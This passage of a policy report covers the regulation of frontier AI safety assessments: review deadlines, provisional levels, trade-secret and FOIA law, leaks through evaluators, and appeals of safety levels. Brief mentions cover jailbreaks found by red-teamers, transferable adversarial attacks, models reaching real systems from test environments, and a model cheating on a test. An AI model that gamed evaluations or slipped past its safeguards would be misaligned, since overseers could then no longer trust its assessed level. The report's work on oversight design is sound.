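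A ten-month wait would cost an AI developer far more than it costs a drug company, which may sell a successful drug for over a decade. A model that was the best in the world when its review began would be well behind by the end. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. That is about 12 points in ten months, roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro.

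The FDA's review period also covers different work from an AI assessor's. Drug companies spend years on trials before they apply, and the FDA mostly examines their data, whereas an AI assessor would have to run many of its own tests during the review. A short review would be more realistic if developers had to submit thorough test results with the model, as drug companies do with their applications, but the assessor would depend more on the developer's work.

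### When the deadline passes

The FDA has opposite rules for what happens when its review time runs out. A company can start testing a new drug on people 30 days after it sends the agency its plans, unless the agency objects. But it can't sell the drug until the FDA approves it, even if the agency misses its target date. The difference makes sense because a first trial exposes a small number of volunteers under medical supervision, while a sale can expose anyone.

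If models are released by default when an assessor is slow, the public bears the risk. Under a default of holding them, developers and users may wait months for a harmless model because the assessor is short of staff, and the assessor has less reason to hurry. Congress could limit these delays by allowing only short extensions, each with written reasons from a named official.

Congress could also follow the FDA and use both rules. If the assessor missed its deadline, the developer could offer the model to a small group of vetted users but not to the public. A minor update far below every threshold could go ahead without waiting.

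### Provisional levels and earlier starts

An assessor could also give each model a provisional level within days, using automated tests and the level of the most similar model it has already assessed. If it was unsure between two levels, it would choose the higher one. Users might face unnecessary refusals for a few weeks until the slower tests finished.

Provisional decisions can last too long. Since 1992, the FDA has approved some drugs for serious conditions on early evidence, provided the company runs a further trial. In 2011, it approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, on these terms. The further trial found no benefit in 2019, but the approval lasted until 2023. A provisional safety level should therefore expire on a fixed date. If the developer had delayed the tests, the model would then need the next level's safeguards.

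The assessor can gain time by starting before the model is finished. METR received a first version of GPT-5 four weeks before its release, and SecureBio tested two early versions of GPT-5.5. But Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change so much in 20 business days that the results no longer apply to the released version. The assessor could run its slow tests on the early version and repeat a sample of quick ones on the final version. If the two versions' results differed greatly, it would need to repeat the slow tests too.

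Staged release lets the assessor learn from real use while few people have the model. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, but planned to open it to paying users "over the coming days", which left too little time to learn much. Anthropic was stricter with Mythos Preview, but Transformer reported that central banks and intelligence agencies outside the United States worried they were at a disadvantage because Anthropic had given access mostly to American organisations.

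### What counts as a new model

All these rules need to define what counts as a new model, because developers change their products constantly. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. On 22 September it added an appendix on two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and a week later it added another on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. An assessor that looked only for new weights would ignore dots, though an agent that runs all the time has more opportunities to do damage than one that waits for instructions.

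Anthropic's policy requires a new discussion of risk when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in its last Risk Report. Anthropic decides what counts as significant. A regulator could set a numerical threshold instead, but would have to choose carefully what to compare the new model with.

Suppose that a three-point gain on Epoch's index triggers a full assessment and that the assessor has already assessed Claude Opus 4.5. The table lists Anthropic's largest public models from that model onward.

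| Model | Release | Score | Gain over the previous model | Gain over the last fully assessed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 149.62 | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 155.55 | 5.93 (assess) | 5.93 (assess) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 156.31 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 158.27 | 1.96 | 2.72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 161.00 | 2.73 | 5.45 (assess) |

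If the regulator compared each model with the previous one, Fable 5 would not get a full assessment, because Anthropic had improved its models in small steps. Comparing it with the last fully assessed model would trigger one. Epoch's scores are too uncertain for a real three-point rule, and they measure general ability, so a regulator should use its own cyber and biology tests, although small steps would cause the same problem on any scale.

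A score also won't show that a developer has added a tool or loosened a filter. The FDA's rules for changes to how a company makes an approved drug are a better guide. The company needs approval before it makes a major change. For moderate changes, it notifies the agency and usually waits 30 days, though it can make some immediately. It lists minor changes in a yearly report.

A tiered system for AI might require a full assessment for a large gain in ability, and a week's notice for new tools, more autonomy or weaker safeguards. Developers could report bug fixes and stricter filters in a yearly list. Under this system, Anthropic would have had to give notice before it loosened Claude Fable 5's biology filters in August. Developers would first sort the changes themselves, so the assessor would need to check some of those they called minor.

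### Two calendars for one model

As an illustration, suppose a developer finishes training a model on day 0 and spends four weeks on final tuning and safeguards. Experts then find a jailbreak after two weeks of probing, and the developer takes a week to fix it. The table compares a 30-day review of the finished model, with release by default, against an early review with a provisional level, staged release and a hold by default.

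| Day | Finished-model review, release by default | Early review, hold by default |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Staff start using the model | Assessor receives the model |
| 3 | | Assessor sets a provisional level; staff start using the model |
| 28 | Assessor receives the final version and runs automated tests | Assessor finishes its slow tests, repeats quick ones on the final version and starts probing the safeguards |
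| 35 | Expert probing starts | Vetted partners get the model |
| 42 | | Experts find the jailbreak |
| 49 | Experts find the jailbreak | Developer supplies a fix |
| 56 | Developer supplies a fix | Assessor finishes the retest and sets the final level; public release |
| 58 | Public release, after two days of retesting | |

The public gets the model at almost the same time under both designs. But with the early review, the assessor has a full week to check the fix, and the developer's staff don't use the model until it has a provisional level. The partners have a model with an undiscovered jailbreak for a week, so the developer has to choose them carefully.

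If the retest takes two weeks longer than planned, the developer still releases the model on day 58 under the finished-model design, with safeguards that nobody outside the company has verified. Under the early review, public release is delayed to day 70. Developers would object strongly, because two weeks is more than a quarter of the time a leading model typically stays ahead. If the final tuning changed the model a lot, the assessor would have to restart its slow tests on day 35 and would finish around day 60.

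The early review also occupies the assessor for 56 days instead of 30. Because new models arrive every few weeks, the assessor would have to conduct several reviews at once.

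## Protecting trade secrets and hazardous findings

An assessor that conducts several reviews at once will hold secrets from rival companies. It will also accumulate ways to make their models do dangerous things.

Commercial secrets, such as a model's weights, the developer's training methods and its product plans, would help a competitor. They belong to the developer, and the assessor rarely has a good reason to share them.

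Hazardous findings would help an attacker. They include ways past a model's safeguards and dangerous answers the model gave during tests, such as instructions for making a weapon. The developer usually needs to be told quickly, but the assessor may have to withhold some details from it.

Weights are both kinds of secret. A competitor could copy the model, and a criminal could strip out its safety training.

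### Who needs to know about a hazardous finding

Security researchers who find a flaw in software usually tell its maker privately and publish later. Google's Project Zero normally gives the maker 90 days to fix the flaw. An assessor that finds a jailbreak could do much the same, and should tell the developer as soon as it has confirmed the problem.

Other developers may need a warning too. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) showed that some attacks developed on models with public weights also worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. An assessor could describe such a weakness to every developer without revealing whose model it was testing. If a model finds a flaw in another company's software, as Astra did in Chrome's JavaScript engine, that company should hear about it first.

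Weapons information calls for more caution. A developer can train its model to refuse questions on a topic without reading the model's most dangerous answer. So the assessor could report the topic and how serious the problem is, and let only a few people see the answer itself. But if the test runs on the developer's servers, the logs there may still contain the answer. The two sides should agree beforehand who can read those logs and when to delete them.

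Government assessors may also know things they can't legally tell the developer. The US nuclear weapons agency had this problem in 2025, when it helped Anthropic build a filter for nuclear questions. It gave the company a curated list of warning signs and kept the underlying secrets to itself.

### What American law protects

The Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905) makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets they learn through their work without legal authority. Offenders can go to prison for up to a year and lose their jobs.

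The act also covers a few outsiders, such as people acting for the Federal Housing Finance Agency, but not private assessors. *Protection Of Government Property*, part of an archived Department of Justice manual, instructs prosecutors to prove that the person was a US officer or employee. So an NSA employee who leaked OpenAI's training methods could be prosecuted under the act, but a licensed assessor's employee who leaked them probably could not.

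Other laws cover part of this gap. Anyone who deliberately steals a trade secret to benefit someone else may be committing a federal crime, and a developer can sue an assessor that breaks a confidentiality agreement. Neither helps much if an assessor is careless, because the crime requires intent and a non-profit with a few dozen staff could not pay for the loss of a model worth billions of dollars.

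The federal pesticide law described in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) makes it a crime for government employees and contractors to wrongfully disclose trade secrets. An AI law could extend the same penalty to licensed assessors, including those hired by developers.

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) creates a different risk, because it lets anyone request records from a federal agency. Exemption 4 allows the agency to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information that it obtained from someone else. For decades, when a company was required to submit information, courts usually treated it as confidential only if its release would cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information.

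The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019), a case about a newspaper's request for data on food stamp spending at individual stores. The Court ruled that information is confidential at least when its owner actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether the assurance is required.

According to the Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling*, an agency's assurance of confidentiality can be explicit or implied. But if the agency announces in advance that it will publish certain information, that information stops being confidential when a company submits it. A federal assessor could therefore settle most arguments about secrecy before it receives a model by publishing rules on what it will disclose.

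Since 2016, the FOIA Improvement Act has also required an agency that withholds information to reasonably foresee that its release would harm an interest protected by an exemption (Jenner & Block, 2022). Courts have disagreed about what this means for commercial information.

Exemption 4 is less useful for hazardous findings. It covers information the government obtained from others, so it might not cover a jailbreak that CAISI's own staff discovered. FOIA also has no general exemption for dangerous information. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Navy had withheld data and maps showing how far an explosion at a naval weapons store could reach, citing an exemption for personnel rules. The Supreme Court ruled that the exemption did not apply. It suggested that the government could classify such information or ask Congress for a new exemption.

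A government assessor could protect many of its findings by classifying them. Executive Order 13526, from 2009, lets officials classify certain information if its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security. FOIA exempts properly classified records, and contractors with security clearances can go to prison for leaking them. But a developer's engineers may then need clearances to read the evidence about their own model, which could delay a fix.

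Officials also can't use the order to classify information that the government doesn't own, produce or control. If SecureBio, working only for Anthropic, found that a model could design a dangerous virus, classification would not stop SecureBio from publishing the design. Information about nuclear weapon design is an exception, because the Atomic Energy Act treats it as secret from the moment it exists, whoever wrote it.

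The June 2026 executive order recognises developers' concerns by making early government access subject to requirements on confidentiality, intellectual property and insider risk. But the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out that the order did not specify which legal protections developers would get, and the framework that should specify them is still unpublished.

### When using a secret becomes a taking

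The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. *Monsanto* established that this can include trade secrets.

Monsanto had to submit health, safety and environmental data before it could sell its pesticides, and it had spent more than $23.6 million on such data. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could publish some of the data and use it to assess competitors' products, which Monsanto argued was a taking of its property. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that whether it was a taking depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted the data.

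| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised | Was it a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing about how the EPA could use or disclose the data | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Confidentiality and exclusive use for data that the company marked as trade secrets | Possibly, if the EPA broke the promise and Monsanto got no fair compensation |
| After 30 September 1978 | Limited protection, with stated rules on publication and use for competitors | No |

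Monsanto could not rely on the Trade Secrets Act to protect its earliest data, because the act punishes only unauthorised disclosure and Congress can authorise disclosure later.

An AI law should state, before developers submit anything, what the assessor will keep secret and what it will publish. A developer that accepted those terms in exchange for permission to release its model would have a weak claim to compensation for disclosures that the terms allowed. If the law guaranteed complete secrecy and Congress later allowed disclosure, the government might have to compensate developers.

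The law should also specify how an assessor may use what it learns from one company when it tests another's model. For example, an assessor might give a new Google model a provisional level by comparing it with test data that OpenAI had submitted, much as the EPA used Monsanto's data to assess competitors' pesticides. The assessor would face less legal risk if its own staff had produced the data, because OpenAI would find it harder to claim the results as its property.

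Two later cases are more favourable to developers. In 2002, a federal appeals court ruled for tobacco companies that objected to a Massachusetts law under which the state could publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court said that the government could not treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit and take part of farmers' crop in exchange. A developer could argue that selling an AI model is also an ordinary business activity. But the Court distinguished raisins from dangerous pesticides, and a frontier model that can attack computer networks seems closer to a pesticide.

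*Monsanto* gives the government less support when companies use models only internally, because a developer that never asks for permission to sell a model gets nothing in exchange for its secrets. Still, an assessor that examined such a model and kept the details confidential would be much less likely to take the developer's property than one that published them.

Even a developer with a good claim might not be able to stop an assessment. The Court held that the lower court should not have blocked the EPA's programme, because Monsanto could seek compensation afterwards.

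### Rules in Europe and Britain

Article 78 of the EU AI Act covers more people than the American Trade Secrets Act does. It requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else "involved in the application" of the Act to protect confidential information, including trade secrets and source code. That group should include independent experts whom the Commission appoints to test a model. The article also protects national security, inspections and investigations, so it can apply to hazardous findings.

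Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary to assess the risk and use their powers. They must protect the data against cyberattacks and delete it when they no longer need it. Deletion could make it harder for an assessor to compare a new model with older ones, so the assessor should specify from the start that it needs the data for later comparisons. The Commission can share confidential information with foreign regulators if it has an agreement with them that keeps the information secure.

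Article 78, the AI Act's confidentiality rule, may not cover evaluators whom developers hire. A firm that tests a model to help a company follow the Code of Practice may not count as involved in the application of the Act, in which case the developer would depend mostly on its contract and ordinary trade secrets law. Article 78 also sets no penalty of its own for a leak, though people who leak information could still face punishment under staff rules or national law.

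Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to UK AISI because the institute is part of the government. Several exemptions could be relevant:

- **Section 41** protects information that someone else provided in confidence, if they could sue over its disclosure. This should cover many of a developer's secrets.
- **Section 43** protects trade secrets and commercial interests, unless the public interest favours disclosure.
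- **Section 24** protects national security, but officials must again weigh the public interest.
- **Section 23** protects information from the intelligence agencies, including the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ.

Section 41 would not normally cover a result that AISI's own staff produced, because nobody else provided it. AISI might have to rely on section 24 or 43 instead and explain why withholding the result would serve the public better than releasing it.

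These exemptions let officials refuse a request, but they don't punish leaks. The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes some leaks by officials and government contractors a crime, mostly in areas such as defence and intelligence. The Act might cover an exploit, but probably not a company's training method. Parliament has passed separate laws against leaks from some regulators that handle companies' secrets, but has not passed one for AISI.

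Private evaluators don't have to answer freedom of information requests, except for information they hold on behalf of a public body. This better protects commercial secrets, but it also means the public has no right to request the evaluators' results.

### Leaks through testers and suppliers

In April 2026, a small group in a private online forum reportedly used Claude Mythos Preview without permission. They gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release, with help from a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026).

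The evidence of unauthorised access is fairly strong, because Bloomberg, which first reported it, saw screenshots and a live demonstration. Its source said that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems, and said it had no sign that its own systems were affected. Nobody reported that the group had obtained the weights. That limits the damage, because Anthropic can still cut off the group's access, which it couldn't do if the group had its own copy of the model.

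*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a security executive who thought a leak was almost inevitable. About 40 companies had the model, and he estimated that thousands of their employees could use it. An assessor with 16 specialists on a model would be a much smaller risk. Anthropic itself had also exposed details of Mythos in a publicly accessible database before the launch, so keeping outsiders away would not have kept the model secret.

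Mistakes in a tester's own systems can also harm people outside the test. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which its models had reached real organisations' systems from third-party test environments. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that two of the organisations had not noticed until someone told them. OpenAI reported a similar incident in a test that Irregular ran, in which a made-up target had the same name as a real website. Irregular found that a single problem in one test scenario had caused the incidents its customers disclosed publicly. It then fixed the problem and notified those affected.

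Anthropic found its three cases only because it had records of the runs. SC Media's commentary recommends that every evaluation leave a record detailed enough to show later whether a faulty setup affected it. These records are hazardous because they may show how a model broke into a system, so an assessor should store them as carefully as the test results.

### Testing without copying the model

The safest arrangement depends partly on whether it matters more to protect developers' model weights or assessors' test questions.

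| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Testing at the developer's site | Documents and weights never leave the company | The developer may see the test questions and learn how the assessor works |
| A restricted interface to the developer's servers | The assessor can fine-tune the model or study its activations without getting a copy | Detailed outputs can reveal something about the model's design, and the developer can still log the questions |
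| A secure enclave | Neither side has to show its secrets to the other | The technology is still inefficient for very large computations |
| A copy on the assessor's computers | The developer can't watch the tests | A thief could steal the weights from the assessor |

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that even the machine's owner can't look inside. The developer would load the weights, the assessor would load its questions, and the enclave would release only the results they had agreed on. This would be particularly useful for classified questions. But Charnock and colleagues say such tools need to become more efficient and easier to operate before evaluators can rely on them at scale. Current enclaves also require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

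For now, a restricted interface is probably the best choice for most tests, with on-site rooms for the most sensitive documents. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of an audit team read some material, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They also suggest having an AI system summarise documents that are too sensitive to share, although the auditors would have to trust the summary.

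Whichever arrangement they choose, the two sides also have to control what individual assessors can do. Charnock and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. They recommend background checks, accounts that expire automatically, and access only to the information each person needs. Logs can record who opened a file or ran a command.

Developers may want to supervise evaluators more directly. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October 2026 that one option under discussion was to have company employees watch embedded evaluators work. This might prevent some leaks, but staff may not speak frankly to an evaluator in front of a colleague. A log that the assessor keeps sealed unless someone suspects a leak would give the developer much of the same protection.

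Assessors also remember what they see, so one who has learned how Anthropic trains its models could take that knowledge to OpenAI. Another measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. If this applied to whole organisations, METR could not work at both Anthropic and OpenAI, which it has since agreed to do. A rule for individuals would be more practical, because METR could send different people to each company.

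Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. Contracts may not be enough to enforce these, because California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, refuses to enforce most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. A law on licensed assessors could impose a waiting period directly. Six months might be long enough, since commercial secrets in AI become outdated quickly.

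### What the public can check

If both the test and its result are secret, outsiders can't tell whether the test was any good or whether the assessor graded the model honestly. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that classified thresholds could let the government widen or narrow its reviews without telling the public.

Officials may also withhold findings for political reasons. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days testing AI systems in an exercise run by the US standards agency, NIST, and found 139 new ways around their safeguards. NIST never published the finished report. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, people familiar with the work said officials had held the report back to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. NIST declined to comment. Some details might have helped attackers, but that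 wouldn't explain why NIST didn't publish even a summary. CAISI later stopped publishing, which has made this concern more pressing.

Private assessors face pressure from developers. A contract seen by Reuters barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Information that a company considers valuable can also be what readers need to judge a risk, so a broad definition of "confidential" could keep an unwelcome finding from being published.

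When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI removed non-public information from their report, and the two organisations changed its structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that some of their drafting and redaction decisions reflected a fear of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. An assessor with a legal right of access would have less reason to fear this.

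There are three main ways to tell the public something without telling attackers too much.

| Option | What the public learns | What it still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Publish only the level | Which safeguards the model needs | The tests, the scoring and the final judgement |
| Publish a summary | The methods, main results and reasons for the level | That the redactions don't hide anything important |
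| Let a cleared panel review everything | Whether independent experts agree with the assessor | The panel's competence and independence |

Publishing only the level protects secrets best, but it would give the public even less information than developers publish now. For example, Anthropic's explanation of why Claude Opus 5.5 stayed below CB-2 lets other experts argue with its reasoning, which they couldn't do if they saw only "CB-1". UK AISI tried nearly the opposite in May 2024, when it published test results for five models but identified them only by colours. Readers learned what leading models could do but couldn't use the results to check any particular developer.

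A better minimum is a summary that states which version the assessor tested, what access it had, how certain it was and whether anyone on its team disagreed. OpenAI told Reuters that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. A summary could also label each redaction as protecting commercial or hazardous information. Developers should be able to propose commercial redactions, but someone else should make the final decision, because a bad test result can embarrass a company without revealing a trade secret.

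Brundage and colleagues propose publishing summaries or redacted reports and giving the full versions to company boards and, in some cases, regulators. This would let more people see the evidence, but company directors have an interest in their model being assigned a low safety level, and a regulator may be the body that assigned the level.

A cleared panel could be more independent. Members of the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, for example, had access to classified information about the government's bulk collection of phone records. In 2014, the board reported finding no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. The public could not read all the evidence, but it learned that people who had read it disagreed with the government.

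In January 2025, President Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, leaving it without a quorum. An AI panel would therefore need stronger protection from dismissal. It would also need members who did not work for the developers or the assessor, and it would compete with the assessor for the few people who have both the expertise and a security clearance.

A panel could not examine all 24 models in the costed example in detail without slowing down releases. A more realistic approach would be to publish a summary for every model and have the panel review borderline decisions and a random sample of the rest. The assessor could also publish old tests once they were too easy to be useful, so that outsiders could check whether past safety levels had been sensible. Some cyber tests may reach that point in less than a year. Questions about biological weapons would have to stay secret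 for much longer, because a dangerous method can still work long after every model can explain it.

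## How a developer could contest a level

Publishing old tests may reveal that an assessor set a level too high, but by then the developer will have lost sales. The leading model on Epoch AI's index typically stays ahead for about seven weeks. If unnecessary safeguards restrict a model for three of those weeks, its developer loses much of the benefit of being in the lead. Appeals can also do harm, because a developer might persuade a reviewer to lower a correct level, and the public would then get a dangerous model with weak safeguards.

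Anthropic had to negotiate when Commerce's export order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts", as S&P Global reported. A law that created one would have to settle:

- what notice and reasons the developer gets
- who reviews the decision
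- how far the reviewer defers to the assessor
- whether the level stands during the appeal
- how long each step takes.

### The European route

The European Commission's *Article 52* already sets out a procedure for disputes about the EU's systemic-risk class. A developer notifying the Commission that its model has passed the compute threshold can include "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model is an exception. If the Commission finds them too weak, the model stays in the class. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer and doesn't suspend the developer's duties in the meantime.

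The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold. The developer can then ask for a reassessment, but only after six months, and only with "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation. If the Commission refuses, the developer must wait another six months. Six months is a long time in this industry, where Anthropic had replaced Claude Opus 4.5 twice within six months of releasing it. Article 52 doesn't offer this reassessment to developers whose models are in the class because of their compute.

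A developer that thinks the Commission's original classification was wrong has to challenge it in the EU's General Court, normally within two months and ten days. The court can annul a classification, but it can't choose a new one, so the Commission would have to decide again. No developer appears to have taken an Article 52 dispute to court yet, so the best guide to what would happen is the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which has very similar wording.

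### Gatekeepers in court

The DMA imposes extra duties on "gatekeepers", large companies whose platforms connect businesses with their customers. It presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it passes certain thresholds, including 45 million monthly users in the EU. As under Article 52, the company can argue that it is an exception.

ByteDance, which owns TikTok, tried this in 2023. The dates here come from the EU General Court's *Judgment of the General Court* (2024). The Commission sent ByteDance its preliminary views on 26 July 2023, ByteDance replied a week later, and the Commission designated it on 5 September. ByteDance sued in November and got an expedited procedure. In February 2024, a month before its new duties began, it failed to get the designation suspended. It lost on 17 July 2024.

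That is quick for a court, but it was more than ten months after the designation. At the recent pace, the leader on Epoch's index would have changed about six times in that time.

ByteDance argued that it only had to raise doubts about the presumption, but the court ruled that a company must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is questionable. It based this partly on the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" in the DMA. Article 52 contains only "exceptionally", so judges might read it differently, though it also requires the developer to "demonstrate" that its model poses no systemic risk. But the court also said that companies don't have to express their arguments in figures, so an AI developer could probably rely on expert judgements about its model as well as test scores.

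The Commission made some mistakes about ByteDance, but they didn't affect the outcome, according to the court's summary, *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-1077/23* (2024). A developer would similarly have to show that an assessor's error could have changed the level. ByteDance appealed, and the Court of Justice did not hear the case until May 2026. Courthouse News reported that an adviser to the court would give a non-binding opinion on 15 October, before the final judgment.

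Other companies did better by persuading the Commission itself. Microsoft admitted that its Edge browser met the thresholds but argued that few people used it compared with its rivals. The Commission investigated for five months and agreed. Edge accounted for 5.8% of web page views in Europe, against 59% for Chrome, according to PPC Land's *Opera loses Edge gatekeeper case* (2026). Microsoft's Bing and Apple's iMessage also avoided designation after investigations.

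Microsoft's argument would suit AI developers whose models are above the compute threshold but well behind today's leaders. However, Edge was not designated during the investigation, whereas such a model is in the higher class from the start.

In June 2026, the General Court annulled the designation of Facebook Marketplace, but the ruling came 33 months after the Commission had made the designation, too late to matter much. According to PwC's *Digital Markets Act*, the court annulled it because the Commission had relied on three years of past data, ignored changes that Meta made in July 2023, and did not explain its decision well enough for Meta to understand it or the court to review it. Marketplace had already been off the list since April 2025 because it no longer had enough business users, according to a Commission spokesperson cited in Agence Europe's *European Commission expects “limited”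 impact following cancellation of Meta’s designation* (2026).

An AI assessor could lose a challenge for the same reasons if it graded an old version of a model or explained a level in one line. A well-explained level would be hard to overturn. Apple lost its challenge in July 2026, and Wolters Kluwer's *The General Court Rejects Apple’s Appeal on its Designation Decision* notes that the court again deferred to the Commission's reasoning.

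### Ordinary review in the United States

American companies usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. A court can set aside a final decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", exceeds the agency's legal powers, or ignores a required procedure. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court said an agency must examine the relevant data and explain how the facts led to its choice.

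The court normally looks only at the evidence the agency had, rather than running new tests or holding a trial about what a model can do. Since *Loper Bright*, judges no longer defer to agencies on what a law means, but they still defer on technical questions. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), a case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court said judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Whether a model could replace a rare weapons expert is that kind of prediction.

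An APA case can easily take a year or more. A developer can ask a judge to suspend the decision in the meantime, but must show that it will probably win and would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. The judge also weighs the public interest. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted limits on the Navy's sonar training because it thought the Navy's need to train plainly outweighed the possible harm to whales. An AI developer would face a similar argument if officials said its model could attack the power grid.

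The APA applies only to federal agencies, so a developer couldn't use it to challenge a private assessor's grade unless an official adopted that grade. It also generally covers only decisions with legal consequences. A court would probably refuse to review the NSA's finding that a model is "covered" under the June 2026 order, because the finding doesn't force the developer to do anything.

Export controls are a third gap. Congress exempted the Commerce Department's export-control functions from the APA's rules on public consultation and hearings, and from its chapter on judicial review (50 U.S.C. § 4821). An earlier export law, from 1979, contained a similar exemption from judicial review, according to the National Academies Press.

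Anthropic therefore couldn't have argued under the APA that the June letter was arbitrary or lacked evidence. It could still have brought constitutional claims or argued, as Legion LegalTech did, that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export statute. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court said this last kind of claim rarely succeeds. A law on safety levels should keep ordinary APA review, because an assessor that never has to defend its reasoning in court has less incentive to get it right.

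### How the FDA handles disputes

Drug companies can also appeal inside the FDA. In 1997, Congress told the agency to provide a proper way to resolve scientific disputes. FDA's *Formal Dispute Resolution* (2017) describes the steps for a company that disagrees with, for example, a refusal to approve a drug:

1. The company asks the officials who made the decision to reconsider it.
2. If they refuse, it appeals to the next level of management, which should respond within 30 days.
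3. If it loses, it can appeal to the level above, with another 30 days for a response.
4. After the last level in the drug centre, it can ask the FDA's commissioner to review the case, but the commissioner can decline.

The company can ask for a meeting or for advice from a committee of outside experts, though the FDA doesn't have to follow the advice. Each reviewer considers only the evidence that the original officials had, so new data, or a new analysis of old data, has to go to those officials first.

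A manager can meet the 30-day target with an interim response, such as a request for clarification, and then take another 30 days after receiving the clarification. Two appeals could therefore take four months, during which the drug stays off the market.

An AI assessor could copy parts of the FDA's appeals system, such as having scientists review scientific disputes and not letting a developer save its best evidence for the appeal. But the FDA's drug programme has thousands of staff and several layers of management. An office with a few dozen people might have only one person above the team that set the level, and that person would probably already have approved the level.

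### Disputed test results

The assessor needs a reviewer that is outside its management and can move faster than a court. This could be a small panel of experts, similar to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's licensing boards, which its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, set up in the 1960s. These boards usually have three members, one trained in running hearings and two with technical expertise.

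| Dispute | What a judge could do | What an expert panel could do |
|---|---|---|
| The assessor tested the wrong version or broke its own scoring rules | Cancel the level | Order a new test |
| A fault in the test changed the result | Check whether the assessor considered the fault | Have a second team fix the test and rerun it |
| The model cheated | Check whether the published rules covered cheating | Read the transcripts and decide whether the model showed the ability |
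| Experts disagree about what sound results mean | Usually defer to the assessor | Make its own judgement, if the law allows |

Suppose an assessor had put Claude Opus 5.5 at CB-2, and Anthropic appealed because the model struggled to produce new ideas. A judge could ask whether the assessor had considered the expert red-teamers' findings. A panel that included a virologist could address the point in dispute by reading the model's proposals and judging whether any were new and workable, though another panel might disagree.

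The panel should be able to overrule the assessor on test results, because it can check them directly. On matters of judgement, it should probably intervene only if the assessor's view was unreasonable. Otherwise, the panel would be redoing the assessment, with three people and a few weeks for a job that took a full team two months. Its members would also need clearance to see secret evidence.

A developer that thinks a scoring rule is unfair should have to object when the assessor publishes the rule, before anyone knows which developers it will help.

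### Appeals from outsiders

If only developers can appeal, every successful appeal will lower a level. An assessor that wanted to avoid disputes would learn to grade leniently. Other parties should therefore be able to appeal a level as too low.

Courts are often reluctant to hear such cases. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that doctors who thought the FDA had made an abortion drug too easy to get couldn't sue, because they didn't prescribe or use the drug and couldn't show that the FDA's decision had injured them. In the nuclear case from 2025, the Court ruled that Texas couldn't challenge a licence for a nuclear waste site because it had not been a party to the licensing proceedings. A safety organisation that wanted to challenge a new model's level would face similar problems.

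In Europe, a competitor has a better chance of having its case heard. The browser maker Opera challenged the Commission's decision not to designate Edge, because a designation would have forced Microsoft to offer Edge users a choice of browsers. The General Court of the European Union agreed to hear the case because the decision directly and individually affected Opera (*Judgment of the General Court in Case T-357/24*, 2026). But Opera lost on 2 September 2026, more than two and a half years after the Commission's decision.

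A rival AI developer could perhaps bring a similar case if another company's low level gave that company an advantage. The rival would have the expertise to make a serious argument, but it might simply want to delay a better product. Safety groups wouldn't have that commercial motive, but they would struggle to get into court. The EU's judges have long refused to hear most challenges from environmental groups, on the grounds that these groups are no more affected than anyone else.

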